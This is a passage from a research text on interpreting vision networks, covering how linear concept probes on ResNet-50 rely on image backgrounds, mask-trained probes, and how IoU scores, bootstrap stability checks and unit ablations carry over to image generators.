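A score can also be high because of what surrounds a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a linear classifier, or probe, trained only on images without an object could still recognise that object fairly well from ResNet-50's activations. They then tested how much ordinary probes depend on the background by keeping the object in each test image and replacing everything else with a random image that lacked it. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

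Some of that drop may come from the unnatural pictures, since pasting an object onto an unrelated scene could disrupt the network's own processing. A second measurement avoids this by leaving the pictures unchanged. A linear probe adds up contributions from every grid position, so one can see which positions count as evidence for the object. On average, only 16% of the positive contribution came from positions on the object, though a full interpretation would compare this with the share of the picture that the objects cover. Probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

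A probe trained to reproduce the object's mask, with one weight per channel shared across all positions, reached 73% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 85% for a probe trained only to classify. The mask-trained probe was more accurate on random backgrounds, at 61% against 57%, and 23% of its positive contribution lay on the object, against 19% for the classification probe. The classification probe therefore depended more on the surroundings, although it was more accurate on ordinary images.

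The misaligned probes still captured part of the concept. Moving ResNet-50's activations in the direction of a "dog" probe raised the network's probability for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes. The probes had learned a mix of dogs and the places where dogs appear, which a single accuracy figure can't separate.

### From classifiers to generators

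All of these experiments used classifiers or language models. The limits on IoU apply equally to generators, because they depend only on the areas of two masks. The logic of the sanity checks also applies, because the checks need only a list of activations and a list of labels. The 78.2% accuracy of the kitchen generator's window unit is the same kind of score as the airplane unit's, so the window unit may also encode something broader than its label.

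The stability percentages do not carry over to generators, since they varied widely even among three classifiers. But the bootstrap would work on a generator with little extra computing time. It computes the activations only once, and for CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 reruns added about 30% to the running time. A generator also suits the theory better than a collection of photographs does, because each picture comes from a fresh random input. The pictures are therefore independent, and a researcher can produce as many as the formula requires.

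Generating more pictures reduces only the sampling error. If the segmentation network consistently mistakes one object for another in generated pictures, every bootstrap run will contain the same mistake, and the unit's label can be stable across runs but wrong. Having people outline the objects in a few dozen pictures would reveal more about such an error than generating another 100,000.

Objects that a generator tends to draw together cause a similar problem. Suppose a kitchen generator always draws an extractor hood above the stove. As with spiders and their webs, IoU can separate a hood unit from a stove unit where a whole-image score can't, but it is less reliable in an early layer, where one grid cell may cover the bottom of the hood and the top of the stove. With a classifier, the researcher could add photographs of stoves without hoods or paste a stove onto another background, but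 this generator takes no photograph as input and may never draw a stove alone.

The next test is to switch the units off, but the result can be ambiguous for objects that always occur together. If zeroing the supposed stove units removes both the stove and the hood, the units may encode both objects, or they may encode only the stove while later layers suppress a hood that has no stove beneath it. The insertion experiments give some reason to consider the second explanation, since later layers suppressed door signals in places where doors don't belong. Measuring how much of the hood signal remains in each layer after the ablation would help distinguish the two explanations.
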